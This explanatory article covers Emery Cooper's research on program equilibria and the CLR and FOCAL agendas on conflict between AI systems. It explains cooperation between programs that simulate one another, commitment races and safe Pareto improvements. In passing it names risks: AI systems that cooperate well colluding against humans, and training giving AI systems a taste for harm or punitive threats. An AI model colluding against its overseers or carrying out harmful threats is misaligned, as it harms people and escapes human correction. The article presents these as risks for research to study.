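# Emery Cooper's decision-theory research and the case for cooperation between AI systems

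## Who Emery Cooper is and why CLR and FOCAL study conflict between AI systems

Emery Cooper is a researcher in game theory and decision theory who studies agents that can read one another's code, simulate one another, or know that they decide in much the same way. Computer programs can routinely face such opponents, though people seldom do, so the research is relevant to AI systems that act for different owners and may have to make deals with one another.

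Cooper came to the subject through the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that tries to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) from advanced AI. CLR's *Team* page lists Cooper among the ten summer research fellows of 2020. While at CLR, Cooper began research on programs that simulate one another, and published it from Carnegie Mellon University, home of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer directs. Cooper's latest recorded affiliation is with Carnegie Mellon, in December 2024. CLR's current staff list does not include Cooper, and it is unconfirmed whether Cooper has a post at Carnegie Mellon in late 2026.

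Three works matter most here. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines which outcomes programs can sustain when each decides by running the others. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), by the same three authors, examines whether an agent that considers only what its act causes would choose better if it thought it might be a simulation. The third work is a dataset of questions for testing how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems, decisions in which one's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. Cooper also commented on a related paper, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), but is not one of its authors.

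### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and playing it against a copy

In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview, Cooper's most frequent co-author, Caspar Oesterheld, describes a game in which two strangers each choose between keeping 1 for themselves and giving the other 3. Each cares only about their own total. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other gives 3 | Other keeps 1 |
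|---|---|---|
| **Give 3** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Keep 1** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by keeping than by giving, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if they both give (3 each) than if they both keep (1 each). A game with this structure is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving counts as cooperating and keeping as defecting. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is for both players to keep.

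A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when all the others try to minimize it. Here it is 1, since the worst the other player can do is keep, and the best response to that is to keep as well. No arrangement that gives a player less than 1 can last, because that player can always keep instead.

When the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, a second instance of the same program, two decision theories recommend different acts. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An agent that gives can expect its copy to give too, for a payoff of 3, while an agent that keeps can expect 1, so EDT recommends giving. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal consequences. The agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, and keeping adds 1 either way, so CDT recommends keeping, and two copies that follow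 it get 1 each. Philosophers have argued over which theory is right since Robert Nozick set out the conflict in 1969 (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*). Software now makes the case ordinary, because different people may send copies of the same agent to act for them.

### CLR's argument

Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, wrote the charity's 2020 research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The case for the agenda depends on four claims: powerful AI systems may act for rival parties; bargaining between them may fail even when every party would prefer a deal; the threats they then carry out could cause vast suffering; and research done now may change how such systems bargain.

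Automated agents already compete on a small scale, in share trading and in auctions for advertising space. Rivalry may not last among very powerful systems, since one of them might come to dominate and have nobody left to bargain with. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, raises a different challenge by suggesting that worlds with several powerful AI systems tend to be safer than worlds with one. That is compatible with CLR's claim, because a world with several such systems could be safer overall and still carry the risk of conflict between them. Even a world that ends with one winner may pass through a period with several contenders. Clifton also treats it as an open question whether rivalry will last. In an overview for CLR, Clifton writes that multi-agent research could produce a better estimate of how long several powers would coexist.

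That bargaining can fail at all needs some explaining, because fighting wastes resources. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each, and both know that one of them would win a war with probability *p* and that war would cost each side *c*. Fighting gives them *pd* − *c* and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* on average. If they draw lots at the same odds they get *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c*. Clifton's overview lists what can still go wrong:

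- Each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to exaggerate it, so they disagree about *p*.
- The loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the territory, and both know this beforehand (a commitment problem).
- One side may punish the other for a violation that never happened, because its sensors gave a false alarm.
- Both may have bound themselves in advance to demands that cannot both be met.
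- One side may not care about finding a deal, or may want to do harm.

Clifton points out that everything on the list except the last item could happen between AI systems that serve their owners faithfully.

Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, gave the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" to the idea that sufficiently intelligent systems would find a way around these obstacles (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In the 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grants that agents able to make credible commitments and disclose private information could avoid some kinds of conflict. But early competition may make it risky to adopt the tools for doing so, and some of the computations may be too hard. Even if agents had these abilities, incompatible commitments and a preference for conflict would remain possible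 causes of conflict.

Experiments by Julian Stastny and colleagues at CLR provide a little support. They paired agents from separate training runs of LOLA, a learning algorithm that achieves cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The pairs still cooperated in that game. In Bach or Stravinsky, where two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones, the pairs often reached results that were worse for both than another available result, because each agent had learned a reasonable convention that clashed with the other's. These are toy games, very different from negotiations between powerful systems, and Clifton acknowledges that some very smart people reject the wider conclusion.

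In the preface to its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by AI agents or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Anyone who cares about the suffering of others can be blackmailed with threats to cause it, even by a blackmailer who is not cruel. A sceptical reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, saw few plausible paths to s-risks, since an amoral AI system would have no particular reason to want humans to suffer rather than not exist. The reviewer still thought conflict and threats that are carried out were the most plausible path, and found the agenda sensible for anyone who holds that s-risks far outweigh the risk of extinction. For everyone else, the reviewer expected more good to come from research on AI that simply does not care about people.

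One might also reasonably ask why anyone would carry out a threat that has already failed, since doing so leaves the threatener worse off. Clifton answers that the two sides may have committed themselves beforehand, one to punish any refusal and the other never to give in. Training might also give AI systems a liking for harm, much as evolution may have done in humans by rewarding punishment or shows of resolve. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt any confident estimate of how likely such suffering is than to doubt that it is possible, and CLR offers no such estimate. One reader also noted that a humanity which merely reproduced present-day Earth on many planets might count as an s-risk. CLR later redefined the term by comparison with the suffering one should expect in the future.

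Clifton agrees that humans with trustworthy AI assistants would be better placed to design cooperative systems, but gives reasons to work on the problem now. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, might fail early, so that no such assistants ever arrive. If it succeeds, the first aligned systems will have to bargain with one another over what their successors are like, and could lock in a bad way of bargaining. Competition may also leave no time to stop and think.

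Others hold that alignment would make the work redundant, because an AI that does what its overseer wants will not start a war the overseer would regret. CLR's 2022 series describes ways it still might, for instance by acting on a misunderstanding of human preferences after a catastrophe leaves nobody able to correct it. CLR also suggests that broad changes to training data could make even a misaligned system less spiteful. These replies show that there is a problem to work on, but not that the available methods will succeed, and Clifton wrote that the leading proposals were too poorly understood to judge confidently. CLR also acknowledges the risk that AI systems that are better at cooperating may be better at colluding against humans.

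CLR has since narrowed its programme. On its *Research* page, it describes two agendas as covering most of its current work, and they correspond to two items on Clifton's list. The model persona agenda concerns the wish to do harm. Its researchers study how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, and how to steer them. The other agenda concerns incompatible demands and focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in the instructions given to delegates that leave no principal worse off. CLR says the 2020 agenda still influences this second line of work in particular.

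### FOCAL's agenda

Conitzer and Oesterheld start from a different worry, that AI agents can produce bad outcomes together even when each is almost perfectly aligned with humans. Their agenda describes two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the weaker part. Each agent values the overall quality, as the humans do, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7, each agent gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does best by dropping to 5, and the incentive to undercut continues until both choose 0 and get 2. That is the only Nash equilibrium, and typical learning algorithms converge to it. A bonus of 4 is large when the maximum quality is 7, but adding more quality levels can make it arbitrarily small relative to the stakes, and the collapse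 still happens.

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition. In the keep-or-give game, suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, and gives until someone keeps, after which both keep forever. Giving throughout is worth 3/(1 − γ), and keeping at once is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Giving is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more, so moderately patient players can cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repetition is enough. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also permits many equilibria without determining which one the players should choose, and cooperation can be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, where news of a defection spreads through a social network, a gradual change in parameters took the group that could sustain cooperation from all players to none.

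AI agents can cooperate in other ways, because they violate assumptions that suit human players. Standard analysis treats the players' choices as independent, but an agent facing its copy has strong evidence about what the copy will do, and an agent that reasons as EDT recommends will cooperate because of this evidence. Standard analysis also assumes that players choose without inspecting how the other decides. But if programs can read each other's code, a program can make its cooperation depend on what it finds in the other.

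Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the second case with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If they decide separately, both fund street cleaning and get 30,000 units each, though they would get 40,000 each if both spent the money on global warming. If AI systems with published code manage the funds, each can spend its money on global warming on condition that the other does too.

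A program can simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other never finish. An agent that others can simulate may be unable to tell whether it is making the real choice or is inside someone's simulation. Ordinary game theory offers little guidance on a player who does not know which copy it is, although Conitzer and Oesterheld think the uncertainty can help cooperation. Conitzer says in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer* profile that, with this approach, many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and even belief formation start to fall short.

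FOCAL's aims partly overlap with CLR's. They overlap most in trying to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation, which the Cooperative AI Foundation, in its list of grants, describes as the purpose of FOCAL's research. Conitzer and Oesterheld motivate their agenda with accidents such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms played a major part in a fall of about 9% in the Dow Jones index, and with the hope that AI could help with climate change and disarmament. They want to gain the benefits of cooperation as well as prevent disasters, whereas CLR concentrates on the worst outcomes, especially suffering. They also note that cooperation is sometimes unwelcome, as when pricing algorithms collude against customers.

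CLR and FOCAL are connected through people and funding. Oesterheld worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018, still advises it, and is FOCAL's assistant director. Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer all co-wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation gave FOCAL $500,000, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million. The Center later became Polaris Ventures and then, by 2026, Macroscopic Ventures. Jonas Vollmer co-founded both CLR and Macroscopic. The program-equilibrium paper's acknowledgements list Polaris, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Conitzer thanks the same three funders in *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models.

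No first-person statement of what Cooper hopes the work will achieve has come to light. Cooper and colleagues present the program-equilibrium paper as a way to understand interactions between AI agents and the new cooperative equilibria that transparency allows. The paper on CDT addresses a question in decision theory for its own sake, and the concern with s-risk is CLR's.

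## Cooperation between programs that can simulate one another

A program game starts from an ordinary game, such as the choice between keeping 1 and giving 3. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the others' source code and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

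The idea dates from about 1984, and several researchers later reinvented it. Tennenholtz gave it its current name in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The paper builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### Exact copies, and why they are fragile

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its source code with its opponent's, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. In the keep-or-give game, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one player switches to anything else, the other's program keeps, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

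The same method works in any game with any number of players. Every player submits the same text, which contains the strategy each player should follow and a list of punishments. If one player's program differs from that text, the others play strategies that hold that player to the minimax payoff. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem, which states that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that players can reach without coordinated randomness and that give every player at least the minimax payoff.

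All this depends on everyone submitting the same text. Both programs will defect if one copy has an extra space, or if it words the same rule differently, for example as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand may be able to agree on a text, but agreeing is much harder if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

Later researchers have therefore looked for robust equilibria, which survive harmless changes to the code. Nobody has defined "robust" precisely. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that robustness is still an intuition, and said that a game theorist who visited the poster for his paper with Cooper found the lack of a definition strange. One difficulty is deciding how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. In all the proposals, a program responds more to what its opponent does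 than to how the opponent's code is written.

One proposal is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other. If a proof existed that they both cooperate, both would find it and do so, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it follows that such a proof does exist. The method still works if the programs only search for proofs up to some sufficiently large length. However, it is hard to apply to neural networks because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large network will output, while running the network is much easier.

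### Simulating one opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two of these programs play each other, they start a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain has a probability ε of ending it. The chain ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average (99 if ε is 1%). The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

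Suppose the opponent in the keep-or-give game always keeps. Oesterheld's program gives with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice to keep. The opponent gets 1 for certain and another 3 with probability ε, for an average of 1 + 3ε. It would get 3 by always giving, so it gains nothing by keeping when 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, which means ε ≤ 2/3. An opponent that keeps only some of the time, with probability *q*, averages 3 − *q*(2 − 3ε), which is also at most 3 when ε ≤ 2/3.

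The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld extended the construction to other two-player games by turning strategies for the repeated game into programs for a single encounter. The spacing and wording of the opponent's code don't matter, and the opponent can be a neural network.

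The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, which Filan considered a wasted opportunity. Oesterheld replied that a strategic author might have picked such an opponent at random from several programs, including one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. He agreed that exploiting unconditional cooperators makes sense when their authors have thought for only ten minutes, as in many programming tournaments. But a program can't easily work out what its opponent would do if the program acted differently from how it actually acts.

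More basically, players must disclose their programs in a form that others can run. Firms that trade shares have good reason not to do this, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Oesterheld told Filan that in practice players usually wouldn't see an opponent's full source code and might not want to reveal their own secrets.

Simulation can help both players or leave both worse off. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which only one player can simulate the other and must pay to do so. In their example, Alice considers letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. If the system cooperates, she and the company split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company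 makes it defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. There is still another equilibrium in which she declines without simulating. They also found games in which simulation leaves both players worse off, for instance when their cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

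### Simulating several opponents

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both opponents unless it stops at once. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. If ε is 0.1, the expected number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and 5.83 at the third, so simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below 1/2, the process halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 11% here.

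One simulation is sometimes enough, as in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where each program can simulate one of the others at random and copy it, because defecting punishes both other players at once. But this fails in games where the punisher has to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Suppose player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection. Player 1 can't tell from a single simulation whether player 3 defected first or is punishing player 2.

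The solution in Cooper and colleagues is to make all the simulations stop together. Their program works as follows:

1. It receives the source code of the other programs and an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. It finds the first number below ε, and takes that number's position as its time step. If ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.04, the time step is 3.
3. If the time step is 1, there is no history to consider, and the program outputs its opening action.
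4. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. Without its first two numbers, the sequence begins with 0.04, so the simulated programs are at time step 1. Without only the first number, it begins 0.31, 0.04, and they are at time step 2.
5. It treats the simulated actions as the history of a repeated game, and outputs whatever action its strategy prescribes after that history.

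Every simulation is at an earlier time step than the program that runs it, so the chain of simulations must end. A program cannot tell from its input how many steps come after its own, so it cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. Players of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round are in the same position, since they never know which round is the last.

These programs can use the whole history, whereas Oesterheld's earlier program reacts to a single action. The difference matters even with two players, as in a game where player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double and returns either $4 or $2. The new programs can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time. Player 2's program returns $4 at odd time steps and $2 at even ones, and player 1's program punishes a return of $2 only at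 an odd step, a distinction the earlier program cannot make.

In a naive implementation of the algorithm, a program at time step 11 of a three-player game would start just over a million simulations, counting those within other simulations. The naive version's expected running time is infinite if at least two programs use an ε below 1/2, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But in the example above, only 30 of the simulations are distinct, three for each earlier time step. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, provided that the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

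### With shared randomness

The results are strongest when all the programs receive the same random sequence. They then simulate the same repeated game and output the actions from its last round. If all but at most one of the players use these programs with the same ε, each player's expected payoff is ε times their expected total from the repeated game. A deviation that raises a player's expected payoff in the program game would therefore also raise their expected total in the repeated game. The repeated game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so a small ε has the same effect as patience.

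Cooper and colleagues use this link to prove a folk theorem. Programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff and that the players could reach if they were able to coordinate their random choices.

A folk theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the keep-or-give game, one player can give all the time while the other gives only 60% of the time. The first then averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because it would otherwise get only 1. Game theorists often regard such theorems as good news, but Oesterheld told Filan he had "very mixed feelings" about them because they permit many equilibria in which a player does very badly.

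Filan's main practical objection was that the players have to agree on a source of randomness and on how to turn it into time steps, even though many sources are available and none is the obvious choice. Oesterheld conceded that the earlier program does not require this agreement. Programs with different values of ε still halt, although their play no longer exactly matches a repeated game. Programs that use different random sources also halt, but they lose the guarantees that come with shared randomness.

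Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could create a shared source of randomness. Each player would put a random string of bits in their program, and the programs would combine the strings and generate a sequence from the result. As long as the others choose their strings at random, no player can influence the sequence. However, a finite string implies a last possible time step, and a program that detected this step could safely defect because it would not be in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that longer strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question to future work.

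Programs may also have private random numbers, which could make them act differently in the real game than in other programs' simulations. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the algorithm hides its action and shows a marker instead, so that the other programs can punish it. Filan thought it would be hard to get players to agree to this, because people may feel that their private randomness is their own business. Oesterheld called the point reasonable and suggested that the punishment should depend on the game. For example, a thief who randomly chooses which of 20 resources to steal is a threat, but someone who chooses a random password is not.

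### Without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, each program has to run its simulations on its own random numbers, so the programs simulate different histories. One program may simulate a defection and punish it, on the assumption that the others will join in, while the others' simulations show everyone cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with a game about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If one or two defect, each defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If all three defect, two get 14 and the third gets nothing. A pirate can instead hire a lawyer for 1 gold piece. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two or more pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

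With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers as soon as anyone deviates. A deviator gains at most 4 if the real game is the round in which they first deviate, and loses at least 1 if it is a later round. The real game is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to be a later round as that one, so deviating brings no expected gain if ε is at most 1/5.

Without shared randomness, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because the first pirate can do better by defecting with probability 3/4. The pirate's program makes this choice using a number so far along its random sequence that it is the same in every simulation another program runs. Each of the other two pirates therefore sees either no defection at all or a consistent defector, and sees the defector with probability at most 3/4. What each one sees is independent of what the other sees and of what the first pirate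 really does. If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and the first pirate then gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate gets 13 on average (14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4), for an overall average of 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the overall average is about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 the first pirate gets from cooperating.

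The same reasoning gives the general condition for these programs to sustain a set of payoffs. The other players need punishments that make it unprofitable for any player to switch strategy with any probability *q*, even though each of them punishes independently and with only the same probability *q*. Cooper and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and that a slightly stricter version is sufficient.

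The difficulty disappears when payoffs are additively separable, meaning each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. Average payoffs then do not depend on whether the actions are coordinated. Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for these games, showing that the programs can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

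The game in which player 1 can take 3 from a defector has this property. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, it immediately gains 5*q*, because a defection is worth 8 instead of 3. Each of the other players notices with probability at least *q*(1 − ε). Player 1 then takes 3 from player 2, and player 3 defects, which lowers player 2's payoff by another 3. The net gain is at most 5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε), which is zero or less if ε ≤ 1/6. Both punishments are needed to offset the gain, because each takes only 3 from player 2.

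Other programs based on simulation can sometimes do better. Suppose again that player 1 can send $3, which doubles to $6, but that player 2 now either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 can earn $2.25 on average by keeping everything a quarter of the time, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, keeping everything a quarter of the time earns player 2 only $1.69, and doing so at any other rate also earns less than $2. Player 1's program can run player 2's program any number of times because player 2's program outputs its action without simulating anyone.

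To find the limits of the approach, Cooper and colleagues define a class of "simulationist" programs. A simulationist program can use the other programs only by running them, and can run them only against the original programs or other simulationist programs. Without the second restriction, a program could run its opponent against a program that compares texts, and learn from the reaction how the opponent's code is written. Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that loop forever as a punishment.

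Without shared randomness, no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, so the full folk theorem fails for the entire class. In the proof, a program's time step is the depth of its nested simulations, and a program can detect a deviation only if it is at a later step than the deviator. If the first pirate defects from the latest step that the first pirate's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, the second pirate's program must reach the next step with probability at least 3/4 to deter this. But the second pirate could then defect from that next step, and to deter that, the first pirate's program would have to reach an even later step with probability at least 3/4. This is a contradiction, because the first pirate's defection was already from the latest step that program reaches with that probability.

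Oesterheld told Filan in February 2026 that it was still an open question whether simulationist programs in two-player games can sustain every outcome that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs and cannot be improved for both at once.

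## Commitment problems and safe Pareto improvements

Bargaining can fail because neither side can bind itself to a deal that both want, or because both sides commit too early to incompatible demands. Programs that can read or simulate one another help when promises can't be enforced, but this ability can also make premature demands more credible.

In the keep-or-give game, a program that gives only if the other program gives works like an enforceable contract. Cooper and colleagues note that program games can also represent smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and conditional commitments between people.

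Premature demands arise in a different kind of game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want to annex an oil-rich desert between them. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| | Other demands it all | Other offers to share |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand it all** | −10, −10 | 8, 2 |
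| **Offer to share** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each country does best by demanding if the other offers to share, and by offering to share if the other demands. In two of the equilibria, one country demands and the other offers to share. In a third, each country demands with probability 1/5, so they clash 4% of the time and each gets an average payoff of 4.4.

The first country to visibly commit to its demand gets 8, because the other can then get at most 2. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before thinking it through. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may be committed before either finds out.

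The main reply is that commitments can be conditional. A country could commit to demand the desert unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that an agent known to back down invites others to demand more, which is a reason to drop the condition. In the desert game, a country expects to benefit from an unconditional demand whenever it is more than 80% sure that the other will give way. If both are that sure, they clash. Conditions can prevent accidental clashes between agents willing to use them, but they don't remove the incentive to commit unconditionally.

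The folk theorem for Cooper's programs doesn't settle the matter either. Each country's minimax payoff is 2, so the programs can sustain a division of 7.9 and 2.1 as well as an even one. If each country submits a program that enforces its own favourite division and punishes anything else by demanding, each program treats the other's behaviour as a deviation, and they clash. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player picks an equilibrium slightly better for themselves, the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

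Negotiating the choice in advance may fail too. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the value of a deal depends on what would happen without it, and the players may disagree about that. If each country is 90% sure that the other would back down, each expects 6.2 from demanding and so turns down an even split worth 5. A country also has a reason to pretend to be this confident.

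### Disclosing private information on conditions

Bargaining gets harder when one side knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that proposes a division of some territory to a neighbour without knowing whether the neighbour's army is weak or strong. If the country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, a neighbour that does have one goes to war.

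The neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. In many games, being able to prove strength is enough to bring the information out, because everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point in the neighbour's defences, which the first country could exploit in an attack. The neighbour therefore keeps them out, and war happens even though both sides could have disclosed everything.

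DiGiovanni and Clifton let players make their disclosures conditional, as well as their actions. The neighbour reveals its strength only if the other side's program commits to an agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. They prove a folk theorem for games with such commitments, which covers every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against the others' punishment. The punishers share their information with one another but hide it from the player they are punishing. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for games without verifiable disclosure, covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about their private information, so it excludes some efficient deals.

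Their program extends Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. Before acting, it simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose their information and play their part of the deal. If they do, it plays its own part, and otherwise it punishes. It makes similar checks before disclosing, and it discloses to players who are helping to punish someone else. With a small probability ε it skips some checks, which lets the chain of simulations end but makes the program slightly exploitable. If ε is 1%, a deviator can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

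Cooper and colleagues compare their construction with DiGiovanni and Clifton's. Both make all the simulations stop together, but DiGiovanni and Clifton assume a shared random device with access to each simulation's nesting depth to coordinate the stopping, while Cooper's programs coordinate it themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs can also read the exact probabilities of an opponent's actions, so they need to simulate each opponent only once, and then either play the agreed strategy or punish. Cooper's programs observe only sampled actions, so they rely on a longer simulated history, which also lets them follow a wider range of strategies. Cooper's programs do not handle private information.

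DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present AI system or human institution is transparent enough for their scheme. Sharing source code might itself reveal the secret. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect one another inside a sealed box. The box would report only their decisions and permitted disclosures, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The players would still have to agree on which deal to aim for.

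### Making a clash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to help even if the two sides never agree on what is fair. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, principals have delegates play a game for them and trust the delegates' strategic judgement. By default, each principal tells its delegate to play the game as well as it can. The principals can jointly change these instructions by restricting the delegates to certain actions and by telling them to value outcomes differently. The change is an SPI if it leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played under the default instructions.

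Suppose the two countries agree that if both delegates demand the desert, a substitute for war will follow in which each country actually loses 1. They instruct the delegates to bargain as if each would lose 10. DiGiovanni mentions the historical precedent of single combat between champions in place of a battle. A modern version might be a simulated war whose result both sides honour.

If the delegates clash with probability *c*, each country gains 10*c* − *c* = 9*c*. The gain is 0.36 when *c* is 4% and 9 when a clash is certain, and it is never negative. The countries don't have to agree on *c*. Two countries that are each 90% sure of winning would reject an even split but accept this change, because it raises each one's expected payoff from 6.2 to 7.1.

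The argument assumes that the delegates play the new game as they would have played the old one. This is plausible because they face the same choices with the same payoffs as before. More generally, the theory assumes that delegates never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way.

This assumption matters a great deal. If the delegates acted on the true loss of 1 from conflict, each would demand half the time in the equilibrium where both randomize. They would clash 25% of the time, and the countries would average 3.5 instead of the original 4.4. Making conflict less harmful can therefore leave both sides worse off if it also makes them more willing to risk it.

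The idea began at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where Oesterheld proposed an early form of it in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent gives its successor a "surrogate" goal that the original agent does not care about. The successor gives in to threats against this goal as readily as to threats against its original goals. If the surrogate goal is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will target it instead, and carrying out the threat then harms nothing the original agent valued. This could prevent some of the threatened suffering behind CLR's concern with s-risks.

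Cooper appears to have published nothing on SPIs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's review of earlier work on them includes no paper by Cooper, and DiGiovanni's agenda cites Cooper only on a question about decision theory. Cooper's research and the work on SPIs both concern agents that can make conditional commitments, and both have ties to CLR and FOCAL. Nathaniel Sauerberg, for example, has been a summer fellow at CLR and a visiting scholar at FOCAL, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026).

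### Would the parties adopt one?

One side may reject a change that would benefit everyone because it fears that the other will demand more once conflict is less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. DiGiovanni proposes that an agent participate only if its counterpart would make the same demands were the agent to refuse. This condition may be too weak, because a counterpart might demand 60% whether or not the agent participates, yet have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the agent would refuse. CLR's researchers have not settled whether agents should also refuse to participate with such a counterpart.

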